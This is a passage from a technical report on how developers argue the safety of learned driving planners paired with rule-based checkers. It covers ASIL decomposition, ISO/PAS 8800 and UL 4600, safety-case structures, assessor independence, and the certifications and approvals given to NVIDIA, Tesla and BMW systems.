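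At every level of traffic, the later network crashed less often than the earlier one when driving alone, but more often when monitored. With more vehicles, it crashed 26% less often alone and 18% more often with the monitor. A developer who reused the coverage figure from stage 2 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for stage 5, but the average in simulation was 0.174.

The monitor still helped every version, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound still holds. But this monitor was clearly imperfect, so pB was 1 and the bound guarantees only that the monitored car crashes no more often than the unmonitored one. The bound is useful only when the checker is much better than this monitor.

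Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur and do not suggest that their figures apply to real cars. Even the best network crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor. The cars drove at up to 50 km/h, and all crashes counted equally regardless of severity. The study tested only one monitor design, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the small increase in the lightest traffic could be chance. The fall in coverage is less likely to be chance because it was large at all four levels.

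The set-up also made the monitor look better, because its false alarms could not cause a crash. The monitor raised false alarms in about 0.4 to 1% of safe checks, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average at ten checks a second. A monitor adjusted to raise few enough false alarms for a real road would probably have prevented fewer crashes.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication by late 2026, with a mature planner or any other. It is therefore unknown how common the effect is in cars that are nearly ready for sale, and a safety argument cannot assume that it is rare.

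### After a software update

When a developer retrains the planner, the proof about the checker's code remains valid, but the checker's measured coverage does not carry over to the new planner. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must assess the planner and checker together, quantitatively, after every change to the learned component. This makes the D(D) + QM(D) split much less convenient than it seemed, because keeping the checker fixed does not let developers change the network without reassessment.

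Ordinary development could make the problem worse, because engineers have good reason to collect the trajectories the checker rejects and train the planner on them. The planner then learns to avoid the mistakes the checker catches but still makes the ones the checker misses. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether training on a monitor's alarms would reduce its coverage further.

A developer can limit the work by measuring coverage separately for each kind of situation, such as clear air and fog. After an update, the developer would re-estimate how often the new planner fails in each. This is sound only if the checker catches old and new failures equally well in each kind of situation, so the developer would still have to test a sample of the new ones.

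Wan and colleagues show when a developer can replace the planner without a new safety argument. In each situation, there must be a known limit on the probability that any dangerous proposal exists that the checker would accept, and this limit must hold whatever the planner has done before. The planner must also be unable to bypass the checker, and the fallback needs its own safety guarantee. Under these conditions, the limit on the accident probability doesn't depend on the planner.

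Some designs let the planner try again after a rejection, so limiting the checker's error rate per proposal is not enough. Suppose that every available proposal is dangerous and the checker wrongly accepts each with 5% probability. If its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one is 40% over ten proposals and 92% over 50.

These results do not contradict the simulation, because the simulated monitor had no such limit. The motorway car's stopping rule nearly has one for stationary obstacles in clear air, since it requires enough free road whatever the planner proposes. The drawback is that the developer gets no credit for a good planner, because the calculation counts every moment when the checker would have accepted a fatal proposal, even if the planner never made one.

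Developers would also like to count the old version's safe driving as evidence for the new one. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) formalised such arguments probabilistically. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) analyse the case in which the assessor believes, with probability φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Before the new version has driven at all, the old version's safe record guarantees a confidence in the new version that approaches φ as the record grows. If the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is at least as safe, even an unlimited record of safe driving by the old version guarantees no more than 95% confidence in the new one.

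They give the example of adding a second, independent safety monitor, which justifies such a belief because the new system then fails only where the old one did. Retraining the planner gives no such assurance, and neither would better test results for the planner alone, since the planner also had better results in stage 5 of the simulation.

The new version therefore needs driving evidence of its own. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose collecting it in stages, limiting the scale of operation to keep the risk acceptable while the evidence builds up. For the motorway car, each retrained planner could go to a small part of the fleet first, even if the checker is unchanged.

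## What must still be shown about the learned driver: ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

A checker's coverage depends on the planner it supervises, so the developer needs evidence about the planner however good the checker is. ISO 26262 gives little guidance on that evidence because the QM(D) label exempts the network from the software requirements of Part 6. ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 give more guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network throughout its development, while UL 4600 starts from the argument that the whole vehicle is safe.

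### How a safety requirement reaches the network

ISO/PAS 8800 applies after hazard and risk analysis, which ISO leaves to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083. Engineers apply those standards to the whole vehicle and allocate some of the resulting safety requirements to an "AI system", meaning an element that contains at least one AI component. For that system, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies.

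According to ISO, the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant wherever developers can foresee giving safety requirements to AI, either because the AI performs the function or because it acts as a safety mechanism. This holds whatever the ASIL, so a planner rated QM(D) seems to qualify, because decomposition leaves it with one of the two redundant requirements not to hit the lorry. The planner must also avoid proposals that make the fallback stop the car in fast traffic, and the checker cannot meet that requirement for it. The guidance therefore seems relevant even if a developer argues that a QM requirement is not a safety requirement.

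Abbaspour and colleagues similarly read the document as recommending its guidelines whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model, particularly if developers can link the risk directly to the model's behaviour.

### From missed stop signs to training images

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, takes a hypothetical network that detects stop signs through most of the process. BSI, the British standards body, published the example. The requirement becomes more specific at each step:

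1. An analysis of the whole vehicle limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers estimate how many signs the car will meet in that distance, and convert the limit into an acceptable probability of missing any one of them.
3. The camera sees each sign in many frames. From the frame rate, the car's speed and its braking, the engineers derive a requirement to detect the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
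4. Two further requirements limit false detections to 1% of frames without a sign, and position errors to 1.2 metres.
5. The developers translate all three requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, which falls when the network misses signs, invents them or misplaces them. The network must reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
6. Requirements on the data follow. For example, the images must represent every viable combination of these conditions.

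A requirement to succeed in 95% of cases fits badly into ISO 26262, which expects developers to resolve every error they find. Werling and colleagues explain that this does not work for perception because no present system can detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and always locate them to within one metre, so thorough testing will keep finding violations. They observe that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus from the implementation to the data and the tools.

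In the stop-sign example, the developers found problems in the data that nobody could have found by inspecting the network. The roughly 52,000 images came from German roads, so the developers had to remove signs that do not apply in Britain. Too few images showed heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. People outside the development team then assembled a separate set of images for verification, and the chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5.

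What the 95% requirement guarantees depends on which frames the network misses. If it misses frames independently, it will miss five particular frames in a row about three times in ten million. But a network that misses the same 5% of signs in every frame, perhaps because those signs have faded, also reaches 95%. Hawkins does not calculate the effect of such repeated misses and leaves it to the analysis of the whole system. The mean average precision has the same weakness, because good results on easy signs can offset bad results on difficult ones.

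A checker could relax the figures at the start of such a chain. In the motorway car, the checker's lidar detects some stationary lorries that the planner misses, so engineers could allow the planner to miss more of them. They could not do this for a temporary speed limit sign, because the lidar would detect the board but the checker would not know which limit it displays.

Hawkins reports that the network's developers must also tell the engineers responsible for the whole system if the network does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them only in some conditions, such as light haze. Those engineers can then restrict the car's operation or add a safeguard. The checker's designers need the same information to find out where the planner will most need supervision. A company that treats its planner as an ordinary QM component and never analyses it cannot give them this information.

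### How much relief a checker brings

ISO/PAS 8800 allows developers to rely on the architecture. Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology and the measures that make it safe. According to Hawkins, these measures may be architectural, part of the development process, or both, as long as they are sufficient and an argument supports their effectiveness.

Annex G gives examples, which in the August 2024 draft included architectural redundancy, monitoring, special training methods and ways to deal with inputs unlike the training data. The annex is informative, so choosing a monitor from it does not by itself satisfy clause 10.

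The relief comes as an exchange. If the developer can show that the checker averts most of the harm from a certain type of error, the network may make that error more often. The work on the network remains, however. The requirements that Hawkins lists include the following, and none of them has an exception for a supervised network:

- a justification that the chosen AI technology can meet its safety requirements
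- a safety analysis of the AI system's outputs
- a defined life cycle for the data, with an analysis of how gaps in the data could lead to unsafe outputs
- tests with pass/fail criteria that adequately cover the specified range of inputs
- evidence that gives confidence that the network has no unintended functions

A developer would gain little by defining the planner and the checker together as one AI system so that only the pair has to meet the allocated requirement. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that conventional software inside an AI system still falls under ISO 26262, so the checker would keep its ASIL D. Developers must also test AI components separately where they can, as well as the integrated system, so testing would still reveal the planner's own performance.

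### A battery estimator with a monitor

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE apply the two standards to a component much simpler than a planner. A neural network estimates how full an electric car's battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which in extreme cases leads to thermal runaway (self-sustaining overheating). A simple monitor without machine learning uses the voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates.

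In this doer/checker arrangement, Skoglund and colleagues require the monitor to be able to intervene in every failure mode of the network. Otherwise the monitor and the network share the responsibility, and the network keeps some safety requirements.

To find out which requirements remained, they took the measures that ISO 26262 lists for faulty sensors and assigned each to the monitor or the network. Three concerns stayed with the network: recognising abnormal behaviour during operation, passing tests that compare its output with expected patterns, and handling input signals outside their valid range properly. These need evidence under ISO/PAS 8800. The developers must also show that the training data were representative and that the assumptions behind the data still hold once the car is in use.

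Skoglund and colleagues then tested how the network reacts to faulty inputs. They fixed individual bits of the input values at 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with the originals. Faults in the voltage signal changed the estimates most. With bits fixed at 0, the temperature signal was the most distorted of the three but had the least effect on the estimates. Ranking the faults only by the size of the input errors would therefore have given the wrong order.

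The experiment covered one existing network, trained on only six mixed discharge cycles, and did not test the monitor. It shows that such a network can be sensitive to ordinary faults, but the rule about shared responsibility rests on reasoning. That reasoning is stronger for the motorway car, because the driving checker has to interpret the road, whereas the battery monitor can measure voltage and temperature directly. The checker also has known gaps, such as the lorry about to run out of slip road, and the planner keeps a safety requirement for each one.

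### Grading AI by its role

ISO 26262 has only one label, QM, for components without an ASIL. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions in any industry, distinguishes between several roles that AI can play and grades AI on two scales.

The usage level describes the AI's role. Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside a safety-related system. Level C is for AI that is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that cannot affect it, because the designers have separated it and controlled its behaviour. (The B levels are for AI that engineers use only during development.)

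The technology class describes how well existing safety standards suit the AI. In Class I, the standards are sufficient. ISO's example is AI technology that developers can handle with ISO 26262 alone. In Class II, the standards need additional methods, which are available. In Class III, nobody has yet identified suitable methods.

Under the decomposition argument, the checker performs the safety function and the planner is not part of it. Level C fits the planner better than level D, which the argument's proponents would presumably prefer, because a planner that makes more dangerous proposals places more demands on the checker, and every rejected proposal may stop the car in traffic. ISO relates the uses of AI covered by ISO/PAS 8800 to levels A1, A2 and C, so a supervised planner at level C also falls within the document's scope.

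Unlike QM, Level C indicates that a component outside the safety function can still make the car less safe. ISO/PAS 8800 nevertheless does not adopt the levels or the classes, and developers can use them only as an aid when working out the requirements. ISO and the IEC, its partner for electrical standards, planned the report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, as a Technical Specification, which can contain requirements, while a technical report cannot.

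### The missing route to an ASIL

If the checker cannot enforce a safety goal, the planner inherits the full ASIL of that goal, and the developer needs to know how a neural network can reach it. The developer can look to Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, a gap analysis that compares ISO 26262 with the needs of machine learning. The August 2024 draft sets out how to tailor Part 4, on system development, and Part 6, on software, where methods such as code inspection do not suit networks. The annex's headings do not include Part 9, which covers ASIL decomposition, so the annex offers no special version of decomposition for networks. The annex is also informative, meaning that it sets no requirements.

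*Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for not defining how AI systems should achieve an ASIL. For testing neural networks, it proposes adding three phases to the life cycle, for preparing the data, training the model and deploying it. It defines properties that the result of each phase should have, such as robustness and interpretability, and selects methods to test for them. The more effective the methods, the higher the ASIL. This idea comes from IEC 61508, which rates methods by their rigour.

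Volkswagen teams already use the concept, and two developers report that it helped them find gaps in their data and set objective criteria for release. These reports do not show that the resulting levels mean what an ASIL should mean. To show that, CARIAD would need evidence that networks tested with the more highly rated methods cause fewer dangerous failures on the road.

The omission from ISO/PAS 8800 is deliberate. ISO explains that AI applications vary too much, and the state of the art changes too quickly, to write detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document therefore focuses on principles for building a separate safety argument for each project. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism, but a developer who needs an ASIL D network still has no way to get one.

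*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar view from experts in industry and research who met at a seminar in Germany in April 2024. It says that engineers currently rely only on test evidence to argue that machine-learned components are safe, and have no established framework for arguing from the development process. For conventional software, an ASIL is largely a statement about that process. Some of the experts expected that, for the foreseeable future, experiments would do more than rigorous training and testing procedures to establish the integrity of systems with learned components.

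The seminar's participants considered monitors promising but not a general solution. They thought designers probably could not write rule-based monitors for some learned components, and that monitors might restrict a system too much. Protecting a network with conventional components increases confidence, but Troubitsyna and colleagues report that it also gives up much of the benefit of the network's ability to generalise. In the motorway car, for instance, the planner may have learned to drive past harmless litter, but the checker still stops the car for it.

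*Taming Silent Failures* is much more optimistic. It suggests pairing a network responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B, and calls this ASIL decomposition. With an ASIL B monitor, the permitted splits require the network to meet ASIL B too, which is the problem the monitor was supposed to solve. The paper's connection to ISO/PAS 8800 is more convincing. Whenever the monitor detects a violation, the system records the data and the broken rule, which developers can use to improve the network or the rule.

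### An argument that has to stay true after release

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument, which supports the safety requirements on the AI system with structured reasoning and evidence. The clause covers both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Annex B gives an example, which in the August 2024 draft uses supervised machine learning (training on labelled examples). The annex also includes "assurance claim points", where the developer adds reasons to trust a particular assumption, inference or piece of evidence. If the argument for the motorway planner relies on tests with synthetic rain, an assurance claim point could explain why the results should carry over to real rain.

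Clause 14 continues the work after the car is on the road. Its topics include periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument, collecting field data and assessing newly discovered risks. It also covers validating and approving a retrained network again before redeployment. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) likewise describes run-time monitoring and adaptation to real-world data as parts of the life cycle that the document sets out.

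These provisions are consistent with the evidence that coverage changes when the planner changes. A company that retrains its planner would have to revisit the argument for the network even if the checker stays the same.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

UL 4600 has no equivalent of an ASIL split. As a goal-based standard, it specifies what a safety case must establish and leaves the developer to choose the means. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite it as an example of a trend among developers of new technologies towards justifying safety by outcomes and behaviour instead of detailed conformance to a prescribed method.

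The standard guides developers through prompts, which are topics for the safety case. Developers must address every mandatory prompt. They may leave out a required prompt only if it does not fit the vehicle, and a highly recommended one only with a reason. Recommended prompts are optional. The topics include the training data, the robustness of learned functions, changes to those functions after release, common causes that could make redundant components fail together, and the car's ability to detect faults and departures from its intended conditions while driving.

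In such a case, a developer may accept one of the planner's weaknesses if the evidence shows that the checker averts nearly all the harm from it. But under UL 4600 the developer can't rely on having classified the planner as QM, because that classification doesn't describe how the planner behaves. An independent assessor has to be able to follow the reasoning from the planner's mistakes to an acceptable risk for the whole car.

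This freedom means that two companies could satisfy UL 4600 with very different arguments about similar networks, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 at least gives the developer a sequence of tasks and documents. UL 4600 partly compensates by requiring safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the company has reason to doubt the claim, even if there has been no crash.

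Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the motorway planner makes at most one fatal proposal in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars reaches that total once each car has driven for ten hours. If the claim is true, the chance of five or more fatal proposals in that time is less than 1%, so five would be a sensible threshold. The company could count fatal proposals from the checker's records, after removing false alarms. Those records would omit fatal proposals that the checker wrongly approved, so the company would also have to examine crashes and near misses.

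### A safety-case fragment for the motorway car

Bloomfield and colleagues developed a template for a learned component with a monitor for Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory. Their example is a sensor, but the structure also suits a planner. Three claims support the main one: that the learned component has the required property, that "guards" detect when it is about to leave its safe limits, and that a recovery action then brings the system back. A side claim explains why these three are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues consider the structure unremarkable and put most of their reasoning into the side claim.

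The template also includes defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. The developer searches for them and answers each with more evidence, a design change or a weaker claim.

For the motorway car, the main claim could be that it hits a stationary obstacle at most once in 100 million hours. The supporting claims might then look like this:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible defeater | Concerns the network? |
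|---|---|---|---|
| The planner makes at most one fatal proposal in 10,000 hours | Road and simulator trials; records of the data and training | The trials included too little bad weather | Yes |
| The checker rejects every trajectory that leaves too little room to stop | Proof of the stopping rule; lidar tests | A black lorry absorbs the laser | No |
| The fallback stops the car after every rejection | Tests of the switchover and the brakes | The tests used only dry roads | No |
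| Side claim: the checker and fallback avert 99.99% of this planner's fatal proposals | Tests with mistakes made by the current planner | The mistakes came from an older version | Yes |
| Side claim: no common cause defeats both the planner and the checker | Dependent failure analysis | Both teams worked from the same wrong definition | Yes |
| Separate goal: the car stops needlessly at most once in 100,000 hours | Rejections and false alarms in road trials | The trial routes had little traffic | Yes |

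Four of the six claims still concern the network. The claim about common causes also partly concerns the checker, and the last claim covers both the checker's false alarms and the planner's bad proposals.

The first claim needs a ten-thousandth of the test hours that the main claim would need on its own, provided the developer can defend the coverage figure for this planner. The claim about needless stops needs ten times as many hours as the first. With a very good checker, showing that the car seldom stops without reason may therefore be harder than showing that the planner seldom proposes something fatal.

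In the best case, a stopping rule would limit the risk whatever the planner proposes. The first claim would then be unnecessary, and the coverage claim would no longer be about this particular planner. The claim about needless stops would still be needed, and some safety goals would remain because no such rule exists for them.

Bloomfield and colleagues draw the evidence for a learned component from trials and from its development, including the suitability of the algorithm, the quality of the data and the training process. Good development can justify some initial confidence, which the trials then confirm or weaken. Bloomfield and colleagues call the step that combines the two extremely important and technically challenging. It is hard because a well-documented training process does not indicate how many fatal proposals to expect in 10,000 hours.

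The measurements also leave much to be shown. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues thought it plausible to claim that a tracking system identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least one second. Perception has improved since then, but a developer must still convert such a percentage into dangerous failures per hour. That requires knowing how often the car meets pedestrians, whether the system misses the same people repeatedly and what the planner does when it misses them.

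Workshops with outside experts produced several defeaters for monitored components. The component and its guard may find the same situations difficult. A guard that intervenes too readily may make the wider system unsafe, and a guard may become out of date as the learned component changes. All three problems have appeared in the evidence on driving checkers, so a developer should expect to answer them.

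Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that a small change in a network's input can cause a large change in its output, which a monitor may not detect if both outputs lie within the permitted limits. For example, the motorway planner might switch repeatedly between staying in its lane and moving left. Every trajectory could pass the checker, yet the car would weave and confuse the drivers behind it. To rule this out, the developer needs to add to the table a claim that the planner itself is stable.

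A carmaker that buys the network from another company may be unable to obtain some of the evidence. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for large language models that turn spoken commands into control of the car. The carmaker usually has no influence over such a model's training or training data. ISO/PAS 8800 also has only a few short sections on value alignment, which it defines as agreement between the system's behaviour, human values and what people expect the system to do.

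Feakins and colleagues built a safety argument for an existing open-source system, Talk2Drive, but had to leave the claim about its safety monitor incomplete because it was unclear how the monitor would operate. They also tested four language models with 30 spoken commands. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to respond. The newer models that have since replaced them may well do better, but the carmaker would still lack records of their data and training, so the claim about the learned component would have to depend almost entirely on trials.

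## What assessors have accepted and refused

The developer of the motorway car builds its safety case, but other people decide whether it is good enough. They work for different organisations and answer different questions, so acceptance by one may have little effect on another's decision.

### Who decides what

The first assessor is usually an employee of the developer. ISO 26262 requires someone other than the author to confirm important safety work, and this assessor decides whether it meets the standard. For the motorway car, the assessor would ask why the planner is rated QM(D) and expect to see a dependent failure analysis.

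Companies can also hire a certification body, such as exida, TÜV SÜD or TÜV Rheinland, to decide whether a component or development process meets a standard. O'Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, explains from experience as an assessor at exida that the profession analyses hardware quantitatively and software qualitatively. A certificate for the motorway car's checker would therefore rest on calculated failure rates for its chip and a judgement of how well the engineers had specified, written and tested its code.

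Type-approval authorities, such as the KBA in Germany, the VCA in Britain and the RDW in the Netherlands, decide whether a manufacturer may sell a type of vehicle. "Technical services" can examine systems for these authorities. The TÜV companies do this work as well as voluntary certification, so a reader cannot tell from a TÜV company's name on a document which of the two it records.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy automated vehicles on public roads. Robotaxi companies must also meet requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

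### Independence and competence

ISO 26262 has four levels of independence for the people who confirm safety work, which Koopman summarises in *Independence and Safety*. At I0 and I1, the reviewer is a different person from the author. At I2, the reviewer comes from outside the author's team, and at I3, from outside the department. Even an I3 reviewer can work for the same company and answer to the same chief executive as the author.

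Koopman considers this insufficient and imagines an assessor who works for the head of engineering. The head of engineering will receive a large bonus if the robotaxi is released on time, and will fire an assessor who refuses to sign. Less obvious pressures can have the same effect, for example if the assessor owns share options that become worthless if the company misses its deadline. Koopman therefore calls a review independent only if the reviewers are technically competent and gain nothing substantial from a particular conclusion.

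Assessors need expertise in both functional safety and machine learning between them, and Koopman warns that a review board with strong safety skills may know too little about machine learning. On the motorway car, a functional safety expert could confirm that D(D) + QM(D) is a permitted split but miss that the coverage figure comes from an older planner. A machine-learning expert might question that figure but miss that the planner and the checker share a clock.

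According to Koopman, UL 4600 requires more of assessors than ISO 26262 does. Assessors must disclose possible conflicts of interest and explain why they should be considered competent. They must not have helped to develop the product, and their managers must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside organisation must also accredit their independence. An external consultant can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry it out, but loses independence by doing both. This matters because firms such as exida offer both analysis and assessment.

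An independent opinion also needs to have consequences. Koopman asks whether the assessor's objections are in writing and whether they can stop a release. An advisory board without a veto may give useful advice, but it probably can't replace an independent assessment. If the company can't release the car without a positive assessment, managers who want to meet the deadline have a reason to help the car pass.

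### NVIDIA's certificates

NVIDIA supplies DRIVE AV, an automated driving system that Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes it as an end-to-end network paired with a parallel "classical safety stack", meaning conventional driving software. This resembles a learned driver with a checker, but Kani also describes the second stack as redundancy for sensing, planning and execution, which sounds more like a second driver. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the company's newer driving model, Alpamayo, as paired with "independent safety checks", which is closer to the checker pattern.

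Several outside assessments cover parts of this technology. NVIDIA lists them in its safety report, and the main ones are:

| Item | Requirements | Assessor | Stage reached | What the result does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveOS 6.0 operating system | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | Certificate pending in January 2025, issued later | The driving software |
| Orin chip | ISO 26262, ASIL D for systematic faults, ASIL B for random ones | TÜV SÜD | Concept and product assessed, no date given | ASIL D for random faults |
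| Orin chip and board as one system | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | Concept assessed, no date given | The finished product |
| Core development processes | ISO 26262, ASIL D | TÜV SÜD | Certified, no date given | The safety of any particular product |
| DRIVE AV at Level 2 | UN requirements for complex electronic systems | TÜV Rheinland | Completed by January 2025 | The carmaker's own parts; Level 3 and above |

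The operating system certificate is relevant to premise 3 because a planner and a checker that share a computer depend on the operating system to keep them apart. The certificate is not evidence that the checker can recognise a dangerous trajectory or that the planner drives well.

A QM(D) planner must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware faults, so a chip that meets only the ASIL B targets needs support from other hardware. The combined assessment of the chip and board addresses this, but only as a concept.

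TÜV Rheinland's work comes closer to the driving software, but its head of automotive functional safety, whom NVIDIA quotes, limited the assessment to the "generic, non-OEM-specific parts" of a Level 2 system. The OEM (original equipment manufacturer) here is the carmaker, which may choose the brakes, the steering and the positions of the sensors. Premises 2 and 4 depend on all of these.

The restriction to Level 2 matters even more because a Level 2 system can return control to the driver after a failure. The assessment therefore did not have to show that software could replace an attentive driver after a rejection.

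It is also unclear which software TÜV Rheinland examined. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion Platform Achieves Critical Automotive Safety and Cybersecurity Milestones* (2025) dates the announcement to January 2025. When NVIDIA launched its Halos safety programme that March, it described driving software that combined modular components with end-to-end models, and Alpamayo came later. A checker's coverage can change when the planner changes, so the result for an earlier version would not automatically apply to a later one.

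The operating system certificate did not cover the pairing of the network with the conventional stack. TÜV Rheinland may have examined some of that pairing as part of the Level 2 system. But the published statements contain praise for NVIDIA's processes and technologies and nothing on whether the conventional stack justifies a lower ASIL for the network. NVIDIA's safety report mentions support for "decomposable safety concepts" but does not specify how the ASIL would be split. At the Halos launch, NVIDIA's Marco Pavone observed that systems developed end to end rule out traditional component-by-component design and verification, a problem that a checker would have to compensate for.

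The CLA also won an award from Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car safety programme, as the best performer of the 49 models it tested in 2025. Euro NCAP's tests include automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping support. The award is good evidence that the car does well in those tests, but the tests cannot measure a failure that occurs once in millions of hours.

NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory that checks whether partners have integrated their products correctly with its platform. The US accreditation body ANAB has accredited it for inspections covering ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and several UN regulations. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but NVIDIA benefits when products for its platform succeed, so the laboratory would have difficulty meeting Koopman's definition of independence. NVIDIA presents the laboratory as a complement to independent certification bodies.

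### Approvals of learned driving systems

The most prominent recent approval went to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which relies heavily on neural networks. The RDW approved it on 10 April 2026. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* adds that the RDW relied on Article 39 of the EU's approval rules, which lets member states make exceptions for technology that harmonised rules do not yet cover. At first the approval was valid only in the Netherlands, though other member states could choose to recognise it.

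The evidence came largely from driving. RDW examined the system for more than 18 months on its test track and on public roads. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes how RDW analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and collected its own. RDW also used data from recent Tesla models without the system, presumably for comparison, and continues to monitor the approved cars.

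The approval shows that an authority will accept a largely learned driving system when a person supervises it. The RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and the driver must always remain in control. Under the five premises, the driver is both the checker and the fallback. The driver of the motorway car is reading instead of supervising, so the car's developer could not cite the approval as a precedent for replacing human supervision with a software checker.

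BMW's Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams is a better precedent. It received regulatory approval with the help of the safety framework that Werling and colleagues describe. In the simplified version they published, the channel that does the ordinary driving is not safety-critical. An authority has therefore approved a car whose developers placed most of the safety burden on the components that supervise that channel.

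That approval gives less support to a simple D(D) + QM(D) argument. In the published example, BMW's three protective channels use neural networks and keep the original ASIL, and the developers added statistical evidence. The system operates only up to 60 km/h. At that speed, the motorway car would need about 43 metres to stop instead of 179. The account comes from the developers and does not show how much weight the authority gave each part of the argument.

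### Why refusals are hard to find

Published refusals appear to be rare. No certification body or authority seems to have published one about ASIL decomposition for a learned driving function, and the accounts of the NVIDIA, Tesla and BMW cases do not mention any.

Assessors may have refused some of these arguments without the public learning of it. RDW does not normally comment on manufacturers' applications because the information is market-sensitive, and it confirmed the status of Tesla's application only after Tesla had discussed it in public. Companies also have little reason to announce that a certification body has returned their safety case. If assessors returned nine out of ten arguments, and the companies fixed the problems and later passed, the public would see ten certificates and no refusals.

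Confidentiality also hides the details most useful to other developers. A certificate for the motorway car's checker might list ISO 26262 and ASIL D but omit the planner's level, the coverage the assessor accepted and any changes the assessor demanded. Tesla's 18 months of testing could have included several rejected versions or none. A pending certificate is equally hard to interpret. In January 2025, TÜV SÜD described NVIDIA's operating system as conforming to ASIL D "pending final certification activities", so it had neither refused nor issued the certificate.

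Some decisions that look like refusals are about a different question. A regulator that suspends a fleet after a crash is judging how the cars behaved, and may never have examined the ASIL of their components. ISO/PAS 8800 has no route to an ASIL because of a decision about what to standardise, and no particular product failed an assessment as a result.

The clearest documented refusal is a general rule in the new UN framework for automated driving. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* reports that an automated driving system cannot rely on software that learns and modifies itself in real time. At least in the law firm's summary, the rule has no exception for a planner with a checker. If premise 1 held completely, a planner that changed itself on the road would be harmless, because the checker would stop every dangerous proposal. A developer can still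 retrain the planner before release and have the new version assessed.

### Objections in principle

Assessors and expert bodies have been more open about their general doubts. O'Brien lists seven conventional techniques that do not apply directly to typical AI models, including tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it and testing the smallest units of a program separately. She also says the industry has not yet agreed how to meet the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, such as showing that a developer has reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same planner.

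This is not a refusal to assess AI. exida works with carmakers and suppliers that use it in lane keeping, emergency braking and automated driving, and O'Brien recommends ways to fill the gap. One is to test a model in many contexts and use the results to predict how often it will fail in a new area:

λ(O) = Σ λ(x) × p(x)

λ(x) is the failure rate in context *x*, such as fog at night, and p(x) is the share of driving in area *O* that takes place in that context. Suppose that the motorway car, including its checker, fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours in clear air and once in 100 hours in fog. With fog during 1% of driving, it fails about once in 9,000 hours. In a region with fog during 5% of driving, it fails about once in 2,000 hours. An assessor could use this calculation to challenge a company that wants to apply its safety record from a dry region to a foggy one. The prediction is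 only as good as the list of contexts, so it would miss a hazard such as pale trailers in low sun if nobody had thought to test for it.

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) finds that current machine-learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Training usually minimises average error, so a network can improve its score by doing better in common situations while doing worse in rare ones. The report calls for components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions.

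Supporters of decomposition can accept much of this objection, since they propose a checker because the network cannot meet ASIL D. The National Academies also hold that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must allow for this, which is compatible with using a checker. The objection is more damaging when the checker itself relies on learned perception. It also weakens the plan to keep the motorway car out of fog, because the component that recognises fog may use machine learning and make mistakes too.

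### What UN, EU and Californian rules require

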